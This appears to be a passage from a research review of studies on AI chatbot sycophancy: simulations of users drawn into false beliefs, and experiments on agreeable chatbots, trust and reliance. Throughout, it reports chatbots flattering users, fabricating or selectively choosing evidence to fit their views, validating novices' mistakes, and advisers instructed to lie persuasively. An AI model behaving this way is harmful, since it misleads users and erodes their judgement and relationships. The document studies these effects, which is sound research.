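3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks at random and reports accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, and makes something up if necessary.
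4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once the replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the truth by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies.

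Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were already measurably more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were, half of all conversations ended with the user sure of something false, and the other half with the user equally sure of the truth. Which belief a user ended up with depended only on which way they had first leaned. A chatbot that made up evidence at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, because the false evidence did not depend on the user's opinions.

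When the team then barred the chatbot from making anything up, spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy. This is because, under the study's settings, when the user states the false view, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will always report one that does. On average, its truthful replies pull the user back toward the truth until she is about 71% sure of the falsehood, then push her further away. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the work with a model in which sycophantic feedback likewise strengthens a user's starting view beyond a critical threshold.

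### Does it help to know about sycophancy?

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it does so. She estimates that rate as the conversation goes on. When most replies are sycophantic, she notices and stops taking the chatbot seriously. Her confidence stays near 50%, so she avoids the delusion but learns very little. Moderately sycophantic chatbots are more dangerous because she has good reason to believe some of what they tell her. Spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, and became rarer from 60% upwards.

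In the paper's model, knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic removes most of the danger, though Chandra and colleagues emphasise that informed users remain vulnerable. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the scale on the paper's charts runs to 60% for naive users and 1.5% for informed ones. Probability theory gives a similar limit for someone who starts undecided and reasons correctly about her source. She can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. They also found that informed users are harder to protect from selected truths than from fabrications, probably because selection is harder to detect.

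In these simulations, the naive user can fall into a spiral even though she reasons perfectly and has no fondness for praise. Her only mistake is to think the chatbot impartial. Her trust is an assumption of the model, so the simulations show what unearned trust can do but don't explain how she came to have it.

The percentages also don't predict what happens to real users. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they tried to keep them plausible, and a simulated user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult. The researchers treat her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but she gives every reply its full weight. Real people may resist better simply because they are stubborn and dismiss most replies.

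*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers a more reassuring model, in which people know roughly how much flattery to expect and subtract it. Suppose two people estimate a quantity at 40 and 60, the evidence points to 50, and a chatbot shifts its answer by 5 towards each of them, so they hear 45 and 55. Each person then averages their own estimate with what they believe the evidence shows. If both expect the shift, they correct for it, infer 50, and move to 45 and 55. If neither expects it, they move to 42.5 and 57.5, which is still closer together than they began. In this model, sycophancy drives people apart only when the unexpected shift is larger than half the original gap between them.

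The same researchers tested whether this happens in practice, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot favoured the participant's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had no chat. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive them apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not measurably drive them apart.

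Conversations of up to four minutes show that a chatbot can favour a user's side and still supply enough information to move the user the other way, but they cannot rule out spirals that take a hundred exchanges to develop. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users. The model predicts this if people learn from experience to expect flattery, although frequent users may differ in other ways too.

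## Experiments on personal and political conversations

Researchers who study quarrels and political questions randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable chatbot for a single session, then ask participants how sure they are of their position and what they think of the chatbot. They cannot count how often an agreeable chatbot leads people into error, because these topics have no agreed correct answers. The main experiments seem to conflict on whether agreement raises trust, mostly because the teams used different kinds of less agreeable chatbot for comparison.

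### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers before running experiments on people. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. Among replies that took a clear position, the human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%.

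According to the paper's abstract, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure is a gap in percentage points, but it is easy to misread as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, describes a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. In relative terms, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as the humans did. The Decoder reports that the gap for individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points.

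These percentages leave out every reply that endorsed the action only by implication or took no position. According to the counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work, this removed 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. With those replies included, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and the humans 12%. By this measure, two of the 11 models endorsed the action no more often than the humans.

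The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. The human rate of siding with the poster was 0% because of how the team selected the posts, and strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend. The researchers got similar results, however, when they used paid online workers' judgments instead.

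### Quarrels, imagined and real

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. The community had judged the poster wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Half the participants read a reply that affirmed the poster's actions, and half read one that agreed with the community. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

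In the remaining experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life, such as leaving someone out of a party or upsetting a partner by seeing an ex, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to be polite and empathetic. One version had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

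The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored with the affirming reply than with the critical one. For the imagined disputes, the figures are for machine-like replies that participants thought an AI had written.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
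| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar questions (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, users of the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than users of the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Their trust in the chatbot was 8 to 9% higher and their intention to return was 13% higher. The reported margins of error imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for users' belief that they were right and 0.3 for the other outcomes, so the effect on that belief was about twice the effect on trust.

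Participants' messages to the other person followed the same pattern. Of the people who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. This may be because the affirming replies gave people less to think about. According to the preprint, the affirming chatbot in the live chats raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the critical one did so much more often.

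The imagined disputes are the better evidence of undeserved trust. According to Reddit users' verdicts on the disputes, the affirming reply was wrong and the critical reply was right, yet participants trusted the affirming adviser more. This evidence is less convincing if Reddit users can't reliably judge family disputes, and some participants may have thought the affirming reply was correct.

The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations for the live chats, so nobody knew who had been right. Both the affirming and the critical chatbot's verdicts were fixed before they received the story, so the difference in trust between them cannot come from one judging better than the other. But this difference does not establish that people would trust the affirming chatbot more than one that had weighed the case fairly.

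### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political questions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with the model without special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

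People rated their support for gun control and how certain they were before and after the conversation. The researchers tested whether attitudes became more extreme, meaning further from the neutral middle of the scale. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and that the questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The model without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected it to make attitudes more extreme.

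These shifts are small, but the control group makes them easier to interpret than most results in this field. Agreement and disagreement moved attitudes by similar amounts in opposite directions. The ordinary model had no effect, which also fits the results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, where an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, switched to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and three companies' models, tested which part of sycophancy changes attitudes. Some of the validating and questioning chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the questioning one. Without facts, there was no difference. Validation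 made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided choice of facts changed people's opinions. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, selected examples also appeared to do more harm than praise did.

Rathje and colleagues measured perceived bias, which is close to measuring whether people trusted the chatbot to be fair. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. Both had instructions to take a side, so participants missed the bias only when it favoured them. In this respect they trusted the validating chatbot too much. They also preferred it when they could choose, and after talking to it they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

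A smaller experiment suggests that disagreement can influence opinions more than agreement does. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always opposed them or always reinforced their view. The share who changed their opinion was 31% with the balanced chatbot, 33% with the reinforcing one and 59% with the opposing one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reinforcement. Counting changed opinions also gives little information about whether people who kept their opinion became more certain of it.

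### Making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested what happens when a chatbot becomes more agreeable than it already is. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The default had no special instructions. The accuracy-first persona had to judge claims on their merits, point out flaws, keep its position under pressure and skip unnecessary praise. The mildly sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong.

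The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. A simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to questions about common falsehoods. The accuracy-first persona still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic persona. All four personas did about equally well on general knowledge questions without pushback, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave way without affecting its knowledge.

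The default model was already agreeable. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. A model unaffected by the user's view would do so 50% of the time.

Then 200 people talked with one of the personas about three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion they rated the chatbot on five-point scales. After adjustment for topic and starting opinion, the accuracy-first persona scored 0.52 points lower than the default on trust, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.78 lower on respect for the user's viewpoint. Neither sycophantic persona differed detectably from the default on any of these ratings.

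The personas hardly differed in how often they changed people's opinions:

| Persona | Right answers after pressure (simulated user) | Discussions in which opinion changed | Discussions in which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

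The accuracy-first persona was more likely than the default to leave people less sure of themselves, although that result weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Average confidence rose with every persona.

People trusted the default more than a persona that was better at resisting false claims. This looks like undeserved trust, although participants could not have noticed the difference in reliability, because they were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree and the factual tests were run separately. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed. The accuracy-first persona was brisk and sparing with praise, so people may have trusted it less because of its manner.

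A second study tested whether the personas affected the quality of people's work. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from a persona, which was not allowed to write the email for them. People who used the accuracy-first persona added an average of about 15 words, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. Drafts improved slightly under every persona, and an AI grader detected no difference in final quality between personas. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since nearly two-thirds of the participants rated their written English as advanced.

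*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a much larger experiment that also made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Instructing it to be more sycophantic increased this gap to 59 points. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that was weaker. The researchers suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as people want.

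The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The default version's sycophancy was close to the average, and the more sycophantic version's was well above it.

### Agreement with and without compliments

Too much praise may be one reason extra sycophancy fails to raise trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied a chatbot's compliments and agreement separately. They measured 224 people's trust in the chatbot and their attitudes to self-driving cars. According to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, agreement without flattery increased trust, while attitudes to the cars stayed largely the same.

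The study compared a chatbot that agreed with users to one that kept to its own position, rather than one told to condemn the user. This makes it some of the better evidence that agreement itself can raise trust. But each combination of compliments and agreement had only about 56 people, so the estimated differences between groups are imprecise.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they varied the style of the reply. Affirming the user raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when the reply was machine-like, but hardly at all when it was warm and human-like. People may discount agreement from an adviser who is trying hard to be liked, but neither experiment shows that this is the reason. The warm replies in Cheng and colleagues' study also had the tone of a close friend, which is different from paying compliments.

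The warmth of an affirming reply made no detectable difference to how much it changed people's conviction that they were right or their willingness to make amends. A flat, businesslike "you were not in the wrong" seemed more honest than a warm version. If this holds more widely, a developer who makes a chatbot less gushing but no less agreeable could make its agreement more credible.

### Does agreement raise trust, or does disagreement lower it?

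The clash between the studies is mostly a matter of labels. Cheng and colleagues report that people trust sycophantic AI more, and Naveed and Fain report that they trust it no more than the default. But the affirming chatbot in the live chats was about as agreeable as commercial models. The researchers had checked this by giving participants' conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed the users' actions at similar rates. What one team calls "sycophantic" is therefore close to what the other calls "default". Sorted by what they compared, the results fit together:

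| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | Effect of the more agreeable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Affirming, much like commercial models | Instructed to condemn the user's actions | Trust 0.43 to 0.45 points higher (0–7) |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Accuracy-first | Trust 0.52 points higher (1–5) |
| Sun and Wang | Shifts towards the user, no compliments | Keeps its position, no compliments | Trust higher |
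| Naveed and Fain | Openly sycophantic | Default | No detectable difference in trust |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Openly sycophantic | Default | Seemed less useful and less enjoyable |

People seem to trust a chatbot more as it goes from critical to about as agreeable as today's ordinary models, but to gain little or no further trust if it becomes more agreeable than that. This pattern comes from combining studies that used different questions and scales. Naveed and Fain tested the whole range in one experiment, but with only about 50 people per persona. Their margin of error for a difference in trust was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect in Cheng and colleagues' live chats is about the same size when converted to that scale, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a similar effect between the default and sycophantic personas.

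These results don't show whether agreement raises trust or disagreement lowers it. Suppose people rate their trust in an affirming chatbot at 5.0 and in a critical one at 4.5. If they would have rated an impartial chatbot at 4.5, agreement raised trust by half a point. If they would have rated it at 5.0, agreement had no effect and disagreement lowered trust by half a point. An experiment with only the affirming and critical versions would produce the same ratings in both cases.

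If agreement adds trust, people rely too heavily on flatterers, and making chatbots less sycophantic would correct this. If disagreement removes trust, people are also too suspicious of candid advisers. In that case, if a company made its chatbot more willing to correct users, they would believe the corrections less than they should.

An impartial chatbot is hard to build for personal matters. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but left them out of their study because people often read them as approval. Someone who describes what she did and asks what to do next will probably assume that an adviser who raises no objection has none. An ordinary chatbot can't serve as the neutral comparison because it already favours the user. Comparing against a group that never talks to an AI, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* does, shows how the chatbot affects people's choices, but that group has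 no chatbot to rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral chatbots, but their ratings of emotional and practical support do not measure how much people trusted either one. Sun and Wang's study gives some reason to think that agreement increases trust. The sharp drop in respect and satisfaction for the accuracy-first persona, and the perception of questioning chatbots as highly biased, give at least as much reason to think that disagreement reduces it.

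### Trust ratings and influence

All these studies measured trust by asking people about it, and people's answers can be a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences them. In the experiment that varied the apparent source of the reply, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the adviser's integrity about 1.1 points more, and its ability about 0.6 points more, when they thought it was human. Yet the affirming reply changed their conviction and their willingness to make amends by about the same amount whichever source they believed it had. Telling people that an AI had written the advice therefore lowered their stated trust without reducing the advice's effect on them. These results don't show whether warnings about sycophancy itself would work better.

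Affirmation had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. The researchers did not control how objective it seemed, so people may instead have called an adviser objective because it had persuaded them. In the live chats, according to the preprint, about 7% of participants spontaneously described the affirming chatbot as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical one. There is therefore little sign that participants could tell from a conversation that the affirming chatbot's support was decided in advance.

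Stated intentions have similar weaknesses, because saying that one would return to a chatbot has no consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, participants had an incentive to answer truthfully when asked whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and on this measure extra sycophancy slightly reduced demand. The two results may differ because the studies used different comparisons, measures or tasks, with one about people's own conflicts and the other mostly about economic choices.

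The participants were also paid. Those in the live chats received $4 for about 20 minutes, and more than half of the 1,713 people who signed up were turned away, mostly because they had no sufficiently similar conflict to discuss. Someone who turns to a chatbot after an argument has chosen to ask, and may want reassurance much more than a person completing a survey. That person can also close the conversation as soon as the chatbot disagrees. The conflicts were in the past, and the researchers kept the stakes fairly low, partly to avoid causing harm. They asked participants whether they intended to apologise, but did not check whether they did.

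## Experiments on whether people follow right advice more than wrong advice

When a question has a right answer, researchers can observe whether people follow right advice more than wrong advice, instead of asking how much they trust the advice. An early experiment suggested that sycophancy puts people off. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. After writing down a guess, half consulted standard ChatGPT and half consulted a customised version that agreed with whatever they guessed. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

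Carro also told half of each group the right answer after each question. Stated trust in the sycophantic version fell clearly only among people who learned the answers. Among those who did not, 16 followed the chatbot to the end, although 15 of the 16 later said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate.

This experiment is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. The agreement was so exaggerated that many participants blamed it on the customised version or the prompt they had to enter. Carro excluded 41% of participants, some because the sycophantic version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Anyone who followed a chatbot that repeated their guess gave the same answer they would have given without it, so the count mostly measures how many people chose to consult it. But the experiment raised the question of whether people need to be told the right answers (ground-truth feedback)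 before they stop relying on a bad adviser.

### Reliance with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people follow right advice more than wrong advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. In one question, someone in a canoe on a swimming pool drops a rock overboard, and participants had to say whether the pool's water level rises or falls. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19% of people in a trial run got this right.

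Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text conversations of up to five minutes, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers gave it either a correct or an incorrect answer to defend, and told it to be as persuasive as possible and to lie if that helped. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

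In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their answer. Participants who received feedback saw the right answer after each conversation.

The researchers also held agreement constant by having the adviser, regardless of its accuracy, agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two. An adviser that was always wrong therefore agreed with two of the participant's wrong answers and disagreed with two correct ones.

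The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question the person was least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question the person was least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: correct answer the person was surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
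| 3: correct answer the person was surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: answer the person was sure of, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: answer the person was sure of, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback and relied more on the advisers with better records. Even so, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 40% would have done so by chance, since some students were unsure of their answer and would have switched anyway. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference.

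In the third experiment, a harder test, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

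The students behind the 67% figure had learned to trust a reliable adviser. Their trust was earned in the sense that it depended on the adviser's accuracy, but it also made them easier to mislead once the adviser started to lie, so the figure is not a sign of success. Feedback helped people tell a good record from a bad one, but they could not use it to predict when a reliable adviser would start giving wrong advice.

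Trust started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and become more trusting as the AI gave good advice. In the fourth experiment, when the AI's first answer differed from people's own, 83% switched to it. After four correct answers, 90% switched, a rise too small to distinguish from no change. After two right and two wrong answers, 55% did. A good record may still increase trust. The early advice was correct more often than the final advice, and when the researchers allowed for this in an exploratory comparison, they found a rise from 74% to 90%.

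People's opinions of the adviser sometimes didn't match their behavior. Students who had received feedback on the always-wrong adviser rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed it. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, and thought it about as likely that it had made honest mistakes as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them.

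### Are true arguments more convincing?

People without feedback could still protect themselves if wrong arguments were easier to resist than right ones. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record could not bias the comparison. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

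That gap of 10 points depended almost entirely on how confident people had been beforehand. The researchers' statistical model estimates a gap of about 1 point for someone 50% sure of an answer and about 17 points for someone 90% sure. Confidence mostly helped people who were right. At 90% confidence, an estimated 60% of people with the right answer would give it up, compared with 77% of people with the wrong one. But people gave only about a fifth of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

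Part of the gap arose because the AI sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer. Across the experiments, it did so in 8% of these conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend a true answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to find the day on which it is half its day-10 size. When the AI had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it conceded 54% of the time. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although the link with confidence remained.

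Students without feedback could somewhat distinguish right advice from wrong. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI adviser persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation, they followed the always-wrong adviser about as often as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to reject particular answers but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

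### Human advisers and one-line hints

The fourth experiment used American adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Their average age was 37. Participants received feedback but were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

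A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers, perhaps because the humans explained correct answers badly. When defending correct answers, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One human adviser said that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Learning that such an adviser was right may still give people little reason to believe the next explanation.

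Human advisers were also worse than the AI at defending false answers. In the final conversation, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap in success rates between true and false answers was therefore about twice as large for humans, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, about half the students had no conversation and instead saw one line from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. With feedback, 25% followed the final hint after four correct ones, and 6% did after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Hints influenced students much less than conversations did, but the adviser's record had a broadly similar effect in both cases. People may learn how far to rely on a chatbot from its record, as they would with a fuel gauge,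 without the conversation creating any special bond.

### Flattery and success

Jones and colleagues had a language model label what the advisers did in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the behaviour most consistently associated with success. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing were 2.5 times as high. For example, a success rate of 70% without flattery would correspond to about 85% with it.

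The comparison accounted for how participants opened the conversation, which makes it less likely that the AI was simply flattering people who already seemed persuadable. But the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the conversations could explain the result. GPT-5 was still highly persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also looked for signs that flattery and validation made critical information easier to accept, and found none.

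The four experiments show how far an adviser can lead people when it is trying to. The researchers told the AI to build rapport and make the participant trust it, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are mostly unintended. Participants had no financial reason to be accurate, and the students in the first three experiments came from a single American university. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, nobody told the chatbot to mislead people. A few minutes with this ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot improved their accuracy on tasks with right answers by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with no chat.

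### Warm tone

None of those experiments varied the adviser's manner. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did, in an experiment where 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each person saw answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, three of them right and three wrong. They could look things up elsewhere but received no feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm. The researchers think warmth has this effect mainly when people are uncertain.

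The same team then ran a larger experiment in which warmth did not increase reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again.

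All participants received the same counterarguments, but the assistant's tone was either warm or neutral. For half of each group, the assistant also tailored its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant without tailoring was the most persuasive. When the assistant was warm but didn't tailor its explanations, participants' confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less. Tailoring alone had almost the same effect. With both warmth and tailoring, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither.

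These differences did not show up in people's decisions, where the researchers could not detect an effect of warmth or tailoring. Among participants who had first approved the experts' recommendation, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Among those who had first rejected it, 9.5% changed to approval. No group read the counterarguments without an AI, so some of these changes may be due to hearing the other side rather than to the AI.

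Trust did not explain the results either. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant. People who trusted its competence more were more likely to follow its advice, but they rated their trust after deciding, so the decision may have influenced the rating. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more.

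This is the main evidence against the idea that agreeable AI makes people rely on it too much, but it concerns only a narrow kind of agreeableness. The warm assistant greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. It never agreed with their decisions and was not told what those decisions were. Praising a question gives people no reason to think their answer is right. The neutral assistant already scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the greetings and emojis may have done little except make the warm assistant sound slightly like a salesperson. The warm replies were also easier to read, and after adjusting for length and readability, warmth alone no longer had a detectable effect on persuasion.

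The two experiments also set different tasks. In the quiz, participants had to judge a bare fact that most of them probably did not know, and tone may have swayed their decision. In the flood scenario, they had a set of arguments to consider and nothing to lose. That scenario had no right answer, so it could show whether people deferred to the AI but not whether they were wrong to do so.

### Agreement with novices' mistakes

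In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the researchers varied how much chatbots agreed with users and tried to keep the chatbots otherwise similar. They asked 24 undergraduates, who knew the basics but were not experts, to repair two faulty machine-learning programs with four planted errors each. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's likely misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot was told to validate the student's beliefs, while the other tended to correct them.

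With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which is too little to distinguish from no improvement. Individual results varied widely with both.

The students relied on the two chatbots to a similar extent, but they spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One student proposed a mistaken fix, received code for it, and spent several exchanges trying to make that code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

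Before and after each task, the students rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The less sycophantic chatbot made them less sure of their misconceptions. The sycophantic one had no detectable effect on those misconceptions, so its main harm was to leave mistakes in place. The number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably between the chatbots. Students who often used AI were less affected by sycophancy.

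Students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, even though they could see the program's performance scores as they worked. They noticed that the program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, but they could not tell from the scores which advice had been bad. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants saw the right answer immediately after each conversation.

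The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the less sycophantic chatbot had better information about the student's errors than a commercial chatbot would. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to endorse.

### What drives reliance when people cannot check

Warmth is the least supported explanation. It increased agreement with wrong answers in one experiment. In another, it reduced persuasion and had no detectable effect on decisions.

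There is better evidence that fluent explanation leads people to follow wrong advice. Without feedback, students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment followed the AI's final advice 38% to 48% of the time after a conversation and 16% to 19% of the time after a one-line hint. In both groups, students who followed the advice gave up a correct answer for a false one, so sound reasoning cannot have convinced them. The AI's ability to make a false answer sound plausible probably explains much of the conversation's effect.

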